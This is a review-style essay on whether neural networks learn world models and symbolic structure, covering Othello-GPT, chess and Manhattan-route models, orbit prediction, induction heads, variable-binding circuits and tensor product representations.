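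Othello-GPT may work out the state of the board using many small rules. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the model's computation is a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. One such rule might be "if D3 has just been played, C3 is 'yours' and B3 is 'mine', change the disc on C3". A programmer would instead write one rule for captures and apply it from every square in all eight directions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work that found an early-layer unit which responds to a capture and updates the colours of the trapped discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such units systematically, by searching for a logical description of the board positions each unit responds to.

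The architecture makes a transformer likely to learn separate rules for different squares. It applies the same weights at every position in the list of moves, but not at every square of the board, because one vector holds all 64 squares. What it learns about captures around C4 therefore doesn't automatically apply around F6. Marcus's network had the same problem with the last digit of a binary number. Othello-GPT overcomes it because its training games cover every square many times.

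The network has also learned the rules imperfectly. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the much lower error rate reported by Li and colleagues, who checked only whether the network's most probable move was legal.

### Chess models and a hostile opponent

Chess was a test case before Othello. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) uses a notation in which "e2e4" means that the piece on e2 moves to e4. Researchers can therefore prompt a model with a list of moves followed by a starting square, such as "f1", and see where it moves the piece. The legal answers depend on which piece is on f1 and what is in its way.

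Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in records of real chess games. Linear probes could decode the board from the model's activations, and editing this internal board changed the model's moves. The model also encoded an estimate of the players' skill, which helps to predict moves in real games but not in games of random moves. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations raised the model's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

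Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, are more sceptical. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 chess models and had each play against opponents that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. None was sound. The results below are for a model that learned next-token prediction from 10 million random games.

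| How the opponent chose among its legal moves | Attempts that led to an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The move the model itself rated most likely | 17% |
| At random | 67% |
| The move after which the board probe was most wrong | 54% |
| The move after which an illegal reply was most likely | 97% |

Soundness is a very strict standard, since one illegal move in a game is enough to fail. Many people who know the rules would also fail if they had to play without seeing a board. The third row is stronger evidence against a world model. If the model chose its moves from the board that the probe extracts, errors in that board should cause illegal moves, but an opponent that maximised those errors was less successful at causing them than one that moved at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted boards play no causal role in most of their models.

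However, their probes read the last layer, while the successful edits to Othello-GPT began in the middle layers. The last layer might contain a leftover copy of a board that the model had used earlier. Training a model to report the board alongside its moves did not help much either. With this training, the most effective attack on the model in the table succeeded 98% of the time instead of 97%.

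### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

Most of these studies measure how often the next move is legal, which can be a very weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game where two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, until all the columns are full. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the position, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because hardly any position has a full column.

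Their better tests apply to any world that works as a finite automaton, meaning one with a fixed set of states and rules for which tokens lead from one state to another. Two sequences that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and the compression test checks whether a model treats such sequences alike. If two sequences lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after only one of them, and the distinction test checks whether the model distinguishes those states.

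Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained to give directions in Manhattan. Each training sequence listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" and "east". Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and some from random walks. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
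|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed maps from the routes the models gave, the maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

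A model fails the compression test on a pair of sequences if a single turn in any of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one sequence but not the other. Even a model with a correct map might therefore score badly if it made occasional mistakes. To check this, Vafa and colleagues took correct directions and added random mistakes at the rate at which the random-walk model made them. The map they reconstructed from these directions was much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's was, so the model's errors were not just random mistakes.

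The faults affected navigation when the researchers simulated detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. The model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for only 66% of trips when 1% of turns were replaced, and for only 6% when 10% were replaced. The model trained on random walks still gave valid directions for 93% of trips when half its turns were replaced.

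An Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same tests, scoring 98% on compression and 100% on distinction recall, so these results are only limited evidence against world models in general. A version trained on championship games scored 0% and 27%, even though its usual predictions were mostly legal. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games give a network little evidence about which bad moves are legal. The championship model also had only about 112,000 training games, compared with 20 million for the random-game model, which could explain some of the difference. In Manhattan, though, more data of the same narrow kind was not enough to improve compression. The traffic model had a larger network and ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model, but scored no better.

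### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that is proportional to the product of two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law of gravitation, which also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't address. This tests for the strongest grade of world model, one that transfers to new tasks.

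They trained the network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched these predictions. For one sample of solar systems the formula was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

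They also trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, then gave it 100 examples in which each board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and checked how it labelled other games. A model that relied on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board. The transformer scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, but a transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71. The transformer trained on Othello also tended to confuse different boards that have the same legal moves. It may therefore encode only as much of the board as it needs to predict the next move.

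In the same paper, however, previous training helped a great deal when the new task was an ordinary question about the board. For example, the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs rose from 75% to 96%. A network's vectors can contain the board along with much else, such as the order of the moves. A hundred arbitrary labels may not be enough for the network to pick out the board, so a low score does not show that the board is missing.

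### A reply: the design hid the physics

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token with a random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were at first no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors only roughly (R² of about 0.86), and the network can't compute accurate distances without accurate positions.

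Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to correct small errors. When the input was 100 earlier positions, probes found the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When the input was only two positions, probes found the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions had in effect learned Kepler's description, and its predictions were more accurate than those of the network given two, which had in effect learned Newton's.

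This is good evidence that the format of the data had caused much of the trouble, but it is weaker evidence that the second network discovered Newton's physics. For short time steps, the next position depends on the last two roughly as follows:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration

Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a network that sees only two positions can hardly make accurate predictions without computing something equivalent to the force. The simulation also used the same central mass throughout, so the network did not have to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues probed the network's internal representations but did not edit them. The result supports the claim that helpful structure can be quite general and still matter a lot, but the researchers had to build in the limit of two positions, which they chose because they already knew that Newton's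 equations need no more.

### World states in language models

Othello-GPT and the orbit models learned only from moves or positions, whereas language models learn from text about almost everything, so their correct internal state is much harder to specify. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites such results, along with linear representations of places and dates in Llama 2, as evidence that language models are a special case of world models. However, a representation of where cities are reaches only the first grade unless the model also uses it.

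Tracking how a state changes is closer to what happens in Othello. If Ann puts a key in a box and later moves the box to the attic, a reader of the story can infer that the key is in the attic. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can make such inferences in natural stories, and do so better than people. Success at this task doesn't show that a model has one general method of updating the state. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can form a representation of a new world from text in their input without using it, and that a few worked examples can lead them to use it.

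Few studies test transfer in large language models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path and the force on it at ten of 450 moments, then asked for the force at the other moments. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt called the force values "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the models also had to guess what they were predicting. Newer models have since replaced all three, and failing this test would not show that a model is unable to apply Newton's law when someone names it.

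### Is this the world model the critics wanted?

LeCun's objection in principle looks too strong, since Othello-GPT generates moves one token at a time and still formed a representation of the board and used it. But people who study planning usually mean more by a world model than tracking the present board. They mean something that lets a system try out actions internally before it takes one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, presents evidence that a chess engine looks ahead, but that network receives the board as its input.

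Critics in the symbolic tradition also wanted the model to be explicit and general. A conventional Othello program stores the board in one place and applies a single rule for captures to every square. Othello-GPT's board is fairly close to this. It has a separate direction for each state of each square, and researchers can change one disc and predict what follows. For captures, though, the evidence suggests that the network uses many partial rules that together have the same effect as a single general rule. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits the network with a "hidden internal model of the game rules and board state", but the evidence for the board state is much stronger than the evidence for the rules.

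Othello-GPT is fairly clear evidence that a general learner can acquire a detailed world state from a list of symbols. The network had no built-in board and did not represent one before training. But the symbols came from a simple world with exact rules, and the network needed millions of games.

The necessity claim is harder to judge because the Manhattan models count both for and against it. They found the shortest route almost every time without a coherent map, so a system can perform very well in familiar conditions without the world model the critics thought it would need. But the same models failed after a few detours, as the critics would have predicted.

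## Circuits that copy patterns and bind variables

Othello-GPT seems to handle captures with many separate rules instead of a single general one. Symbolic systems get their generality from variables. The instruction "write X twice" works for any X, and temporarily linking X to a word such as "dog" is an example of variable binding. Researchers have found several circuits in transformers that do something similar, and the best known of them copies text.

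### How an induction head works

In a story about a Mr Dursley, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word whenever "Mr" comes up again. Induction heads make this kind of prediction. Given the tokens A B C A, they raise the probability of B because B followed A earlier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and must raise the attended token's score.

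The standard mechanism uses two heads in different layers:

- An earlier head adds information about each token to the running vector of the token after it. B's vector now carries a mark meaning "A came before".
- At the final A, the induction head computes a query that matches this mark, so most of its attention goes to B.
- The value at B carries B's identity. The head adds it to the running vector at the final A, which raises B's score as the next token.

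| Position | Token | Mark from the earlier head | Matches the query from the final A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A came before | yes |
| 3 | C | B came before | no |
| 4 | A | C came before | no |

This takes two attention layers because a head computes the key at each position from the running vector at that position alone. In the first layer, B's running vector holds nothing about A, so the query has nothing to match. Olsson and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the architecture so that each key included some of the key before it:

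new key at *j* = *s* × key(*j*) + (1 − *s*) × key(*j* − 1)

Training sets the number *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement in prediction that otherwise appeared only in models with two or more layers. Models can also build the circuit in more than one way. GPT-2 showed signs of a version in which an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position, and the induction head then attends one place further on.

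### How much in-context learning do these heads explain?

Language models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more context. This improvement, which requires no change to the weights, is one meaning of "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, and followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. Ordinary one-layer models never formed them, and their in-context learning never improved much.

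The change made some predictions worse, as one would expect from copying. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter", and a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analyzed a simplified transformer mathematically and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length.

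The formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may have a common cause. For example, the network might be learning at that point to combine its layers in general, which would help with induction heads and much else. Removing the heads is a better test than timing, and in small attention-only models it eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, relying instead on timing and examples. One head in a model with 13 billion parameters followed a sentence across its English, French and German versions. Another handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pairing. The researchers rated their evidence that induction heads account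 for most in-context learning in large models as "medium" and correlational.

In-context learning often means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its input. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the roles of induction heads and function-vector heads in this kind of learning, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output represents the task itself. To find such a head, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and insert the average into a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers. If the model becomes better at the task, the head's output carried information about it.

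Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced it little more than removing random heads did, as long as the researchers kept the induction heads that were also among the strongest function-vector heads. On the measure that compares the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Much of the earlier conclusion therefore depended on the choice of measure.

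Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, may help the more complex function-vector heads to form. In one family of models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, and many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt have not tested their hypothesis by preventing induction heads from forming.

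Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports a 2025 experiment in which models had to learn artificial token sequences from their input. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while removing as many other heads had little effect. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's result because the task was different and the removed induction heads included any that also carry function vectors.

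### Is copying an operation over a variable?

An induction head can copy B after A even if that pair never occurred in training, whereas Marcus's network could not copy a final 1. The head's rule applies whatever A and B are, which is most of what Marcus wanted from an operation over a variable. The rule works on random tokens, so a memorised table of word pairs could not explain it.

A trained induction head might well fail, however, to copy a token that is in the vocabulary but never occurs in the training text. To copy a token, the network needs a usable embedding for it and a way to raise its score, and both depend on parameters specific to that token. Because an unseen token is never the right answer, training keeps lowering its score, much as it led Marcus's network always to end with a 0. Tests with random tokens are unlikely to reveal such a failure, because nearly all of those tokens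 will have occurred in training.

Despite this limit, it seems fair to call copying an operation over a variable whose range the network had to learn. Variables in ordinary computer programs also have fixed ranges. A one-byte variable, for example, can hold only 256 different values. The limit also rarely matters in practice, because a language model can spell out an unfamiliar word using familiar tokens.

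The operation an induction head performs is very simple, though. An infant who has learned the pattern in "ga ti ga" and "li na li" should expect "wo fe" to continue with "wo". An ordinary induction head can't predict this, because it copies what followed an earlier "fe", and there is no earlier "fe". To complete the pattern, a network has to represent something like "the same as the first item", whatever that item is.

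### Heads that turn tokens into roles

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models this kind of problem. Their rules, ABA and ABB, are those of the infant experiment, but they used random tokens from each model's vocabulary in place of syllables. A prompt contained two complete examples and a third without its last token. Llama-3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, completed 95% of them correctly. The researchers found three kinds of attention head at work, illustrated here with the infants' syllables:

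- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the tokens within each example. At the end of "ga ti ga", such a head attends to the first "ga", but it mainly copies that token's place in the example. Its output represents "same as the first item".
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each earlier example and predict which role comes next.
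- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished example, "wo", and raise its score.

To check that a head carries a role and not a token, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts that have the same answer for different reasons:

| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe … | ABA | "wo", the first item |
| ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo … | ABB | "wo", the second item |

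They ran the model on the ABA prompt, but replaced a head's output with the same head's output on the ABB prompt. If the output represents the token "wo", the answer should still be "wo". If it represents "same as the second item", the answer should become "fe". Replacing the outputs of symbol abstraction heads or symbolic induction heads pushed the model towards "fe". They identified the retrieval heads using another pair of prompts, which had the same rule but different answers.

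Removing heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero. Removing other heads had this effect only when almost none were left. The researchers also trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the symbol abstraction or symbolic induction heads, and it was right more than 98% of the time on tokens it had not been trained on. The outputs still carried some information about the tokens, so the roles were not completely separate from the tokens that filled them.

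The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with ordinary induction scores, but 0.86 with function-vector scores. This suggests that the function vector for this task is a prediction about roles.

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models. The nine from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were nearly perfect when given ten examples, and all nine had the three kinds of head. The other four, all versions of GPT-2, did poorly and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the missing heads caused the poor results, but the removal experiment in Llama makes this plausible.

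The same three stages appeared when Llama solved analogies between strings of letters and between words. On word analogies, however, the importance of individual heads correlated weakly or even negatively with their importance on the other tasks. The model seems to use a similar method for each task, but not one set of heads that handles variables in general.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples in the prompt grew. The circuit was already working before the models became accurate. With one example, accuracy was 17%, but inserting activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised it to 88%. For the symbolic induction stage, such transfers worked even between prompts with no tokens in common, which is further evidence that the stage represents roles.

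Other networks solve the same problem differently. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on prompts with one example and an unfinished second one. The networks developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. If the unfinished example is "wo fe", the vector at the last position holds "wo" in one part and "fe" in another, and the output layer reads only one of these parts. When the rule is ABB, the answer is "fe", which is already in the part that the output layer reads. When the rule is ABA, the answer is "wo", and the middle layers rotate the vector to move "wo" into that part. In the first five layers, a probe trained on one rule to identify each token's role also worked perfectly on the other rule. In the last five, the probe tracked the correct answer instead.

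The three stages that Yang and colleagues found are therefore one solution among several. Even a small network can learn a solution. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* describes a two-layer model that learned abstract templates and filled them in with the right tokens.

### Binding names to attributes

A retrieval head can find the token for a role only if the model has linked that token to the role. Models need such links for ordinary text too. After reading that Alice is friendly and Bob is tall, a model needs to remember which description belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that language models use binding identifiers, vectors that mark an entity and its attribute as a pair.

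Li and Webb give the example "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the next word should be "tall". In the simplest version, the network has one coordinate for identifiers. It adds 1 to this coordinate for "Alice" and "friendly", and 2 for "Bob" and "tall". At the final "Bob", it looks up Bob's identifier, 2, and then finds the attribute with the same identifier, "tall". These additions don't mix up the pairs, because each token keeps its own vector.

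*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports that Feng and Steinhardt found these identifiers in every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families, and could transplant them from one task to another. Randomly chosen vectors did not work as identifiers, but vectors between two working identifiers often did. The model also had trouble telling nearby identifiers apart, whereas a computer does not confuse memory addresses because they are close together.

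Identifiers may also depend on order. According to Wu and colleagues, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found a part of the vector that encodes the order of the entities, and editing it changed which attribute went with which entity. This suggests that a model may find Bob's attribute partly through his position as the second entity. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, retrieval by position worked for entities near the beginning or end of the input but was unreliable in the middle. The models compensated with two other mechanisms. If the question is who is tall, a lexical mechanism finds Bob through the word "tall", and a reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to Bob.

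Li and Webb also trained small transformers on this task, using arbitrary tokens as entities and attributes. They replaced the identifier at the final entity with the other pair's identifier. The network then gave the other pair's attribute every time, even for entities they had not used to calculate the identifiers. But when every token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, the edit worked 44% of the time. In that case the network's binding depended partly on which tokens filled the roles, as a symbolic program's would not.

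A model can bind variables correctly and still give a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues describe probes that could still read the right pairs from a model's vectors when bias or a deliberate attack had made its answers wrong. Binding itself can also fail. Griffiths and colleagues note that models that handle images sometimes fail to link objects to their properties correctly.

### Learning to trace variables through a program

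Computer programs make binding explicit, and a variable can get its value from another variable:

```
k = 2
b = 5
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of w. The answer is 2, and finding it takes three steps, from w to j, j to k, and k to 2. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs like this one and no other text or code. Each program had 16 assignments, with the answer one to four steps away and other chains of assignments leading to wrong answers.

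It learned in three stages:

- In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time.
- It then rose to 56%, mainly by giving the number in the first or second line. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top.
- After about 34,000 steps, it learned to trace the chain, and it finally got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

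Training from other random starting weights produced the same three stages.

To see how the trained network follows a chain of assignments, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from "k = 2" to "k = 7". They then copied the vector at one position and layer from the network's run on the altered program into its run on the original. If the answer became 7, the number had passed through that position and layer. For most programs, the number moved from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next in the chain, largely in layers 6 to 9. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses some components across steps.

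The network also stored variable names and numbers in separate parts of the vector. When the researchers swapped just one of these parts between programs, the answer changed as predicted in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names.

Memorising pairs of names and numbers cannot explain this. Wu and colleagues left a tenth of the 260 possible pairs of a letter and a digit out of training, and the network did about as well on programs that contained the missing pairs. It had seen every letter and digit in other pairs, so the experiment does not test whether it can handle entirely new symbols. The experiment does show that a network can learn variable binding from examples. In 2022, Marcus doubted that the deep learning systems of the time could do this.

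The network was also accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, unless the answer was near the top of the program. It has only 12 layers, so it cannot have followed a 13-step chain at one step per layer. But if these programs also had 16 assignments, a 13-step chain would leave only three for other numbers. The network would then have few wrong answers to choose from, which may make the result less impressive.

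Unlike Othello-GPT, this network does not seem to keep a record of the full state. Even at the best layer, a linear probe read the values of all the variables correctly in only 8.9% of cases. The network has to answer just one question about each program, so it may not need every variable's value. A researcher who used only this probe might have concluded that the network did not bind variables at all.

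The shortcut from the second stage never fully disappeared. When the answer is in the first line, the trained network usually still sends that number straight to the end of the program without following the chain. This works for programs of the usual length, but with the answer there, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. When the answer was further down, accuracy stayed high for programs of 2 to 25 lines. The network relies on tracing the chain mainly where the shortcut would give the wrong answer, whereas an ordinary interpreter would trace it in every program.

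## Symbols implemented, approximated or absent

Wu and colleagues' network, which mixes variable tracing with a shortcut, could be a symbol system with a few flaws, or it could be something quite different that a symbolic description happens to fit most of the time. Cognitive scientists have argued over this question since the 1980s, and McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions.

Eliminativists think that theories of the mind can do without symbols. They regard a symbolic description as a rough and often misleading summary of what a network does. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed an intermediate position, limitivism. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit, much as a polygon approaches a circle as it gains sides, but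 that real networks are only approximately symbolic. Smolensky also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which favours this position.

The readings lead to different expectations:

| Reading | If vectors built from symbols replace the network's own | Errors | New combinations of familiar parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Behaviour changes a lot, except perhaps in simple tasks | Depend on meaning and familiarity | Succeed if they resemble the training examples |
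| Implementationalism | Behaviour stays the same | Come from limits on resources such as memory | Succeed as reliably as familiar ones |
| Limitivism | Behaviour stays nearly the same | Are departures from a symbolic pattern, and shrink as the network nears the limit | Mostly succeed |

None of these is a strict deduction. For example, an implementationalist can blame a failure on limited memory, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did with hard sentences.

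### Roles, fillers and tensor products

Smolensky's tensor product representation (1990) combines word vectors while preserving who did what to whom. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject or object. Fillers and roles have separate vectors. Multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector binds the two and produces a grid of numbers. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

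Suppose "cats" is [1, 3] and "dogs" is [4, 1], as before, and the role vectors are [1, 1] for the subject and [1, −1] for the object. The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. Each pair of brackets in the table is one row of a grid.

| Sentence | Subject's grid | Object's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1), (3, 3) | (4, −4), (1, −1) | (5, −3), (4, 2) |
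| Dogs chase cats | (4, 4), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (3, −3) | (5, 3), (4, −2) |

The first column of the sum, 5 and 4, is the same for both sentences because it is "cats" plus "dogs". The second column is the subject minus the object, so it changes sign when the nouns swap places. The words can also be recovered from the grid. For "cats chase dogs", averaging the two numbers in each row gives (5 − 3)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the vector for the subject, "cats".

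McCoy and colleagues use a slightly more general formula:

vector = W × (Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is the grid for one filler and its role, and Σ adds up the grids. W is a table of weights that turns the total into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant vector. W and b can stretch, rotate and shift the vectors so much that a person sees no pattern in the numbers. A network can easily undo these changes, because its layers already multiply by weights and add constants.

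The formula still rules out most ways of turning lists into vectors. For example, if the roles are "first", "second" and "third", the vector for the list Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z.

### Swapping the formula into a trained network

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks learn them in training. Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a trained network and a guess about which roles it uses. A program then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. The researchers then replace the network's vectors with the formula's and run the rest of the network to complete the task.

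They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Reversing turns Q M Z into Z M Q, for example. The researchers tried five kinds of role:

| Kind of role | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Fit to recurrent networks that reverse lists |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | second | Poor |
| Position from the right | third from last | Nearly perfect |
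| Position from both ends | one letter before it, two after | At least 99.98% correct in all ten networks |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | Worse than position from both ends |
| None | present in the list | Very poor |

They then repeated this with four architectures, including two kinds of transformer. With positions from both ends as roles, the average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 combinations of task and architecture and above 99% in the others. Having more roles to adjust doesn't explain the success, because there are only 21 positions from both ends, compared with 729 possible neighbour roles. The method doesn't find structure everywhere, since the formula without roles did work for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant.

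Large language models are harder to test because they have a separate vector for each token. The researchers therefore used the vector at the full stop after a sentence or a list of words, where information about the whole sentence might collect. For each of seven models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from this vector. The decoder was always right on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". When the formula's vectors replaced the model's, it was still always right as long as the formula used the roles subject, verb and object.

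The decoder was a separate network, so this doesn't show that the language models use the structure. To test that, the researchers gave GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences (into the passive, into the present tense and into a question). They replaced its vectors for the input at all 25 layers. The roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list called x", and each token's vector had to encode the earlier tokens as well as its own. GPT-OSS gave almost as many correct answers as before. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

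This is hard to reconcile with the eliminativist view that symbolic descriptions are only loose summaries, at least for these tasks. But the researchers checked whether the answers were correct, not whether they matched GPT-OSS's original answers. The model originally got only 76% of the syllogisms right, and it may have made different mistakes with the new vectors.

### Editing one part of a structure

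A symbolic structure has parts, so it should be possible to change one part and leave the rest alone. With tensor products, this takes one subtraction and one addition:

new vector = old vector − (old filler in its role) + (new filler in its role)

Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS should answer −14. McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's vector for 3 in its position and added the vector for 8, which should change the answer to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved a word or phrase to a different role, for example from the object to the subject, and worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

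When the researchers edited only the token's own vectors, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors and to spread its role over the vectors of many tokens.

The formula might also fit a network that has an unrelated vector for every pairing of a word with a role. To rule this out, the researchers fitted the formula again without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If a list has three such pairs, a formula that captures the letters but not their places would get the order right one time in six, because three letters can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The formula did clearly better than chance in every case except one kind of transformer on the interleaving task and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

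Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found the same structure by a different method in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Othello-GPT has a separate direction for each state of each square, and these directions could have been unrelated. The researchers broke an Othello model's directions down into one set of vectors for squares, one set for colours and a matrix that binds them, and they could recover the original probes from these parts. A board of 64 squares is a very clear case of roles and fillers, so it remains to be seen how far this extends to messier subjects.

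### What a good fit leaves open

McCoy and colleagues chose the roles in all their experiments. A successful formula must capture what the network relies on, but it may also contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. If a network encoded only positions from the left, a formula with positions from both ends would still fit it perfectly, because the positions from the right could go unused. The results therefore show that some scheme of roles fits, but not which one the network has. McCoy and colleagues also point out that the major rival ways of encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of their formula, so a good fit doesn't distinguish between them either. The formula also doesn't explain how a network produces its vectors, since most networks have no step that computes a tensor product.

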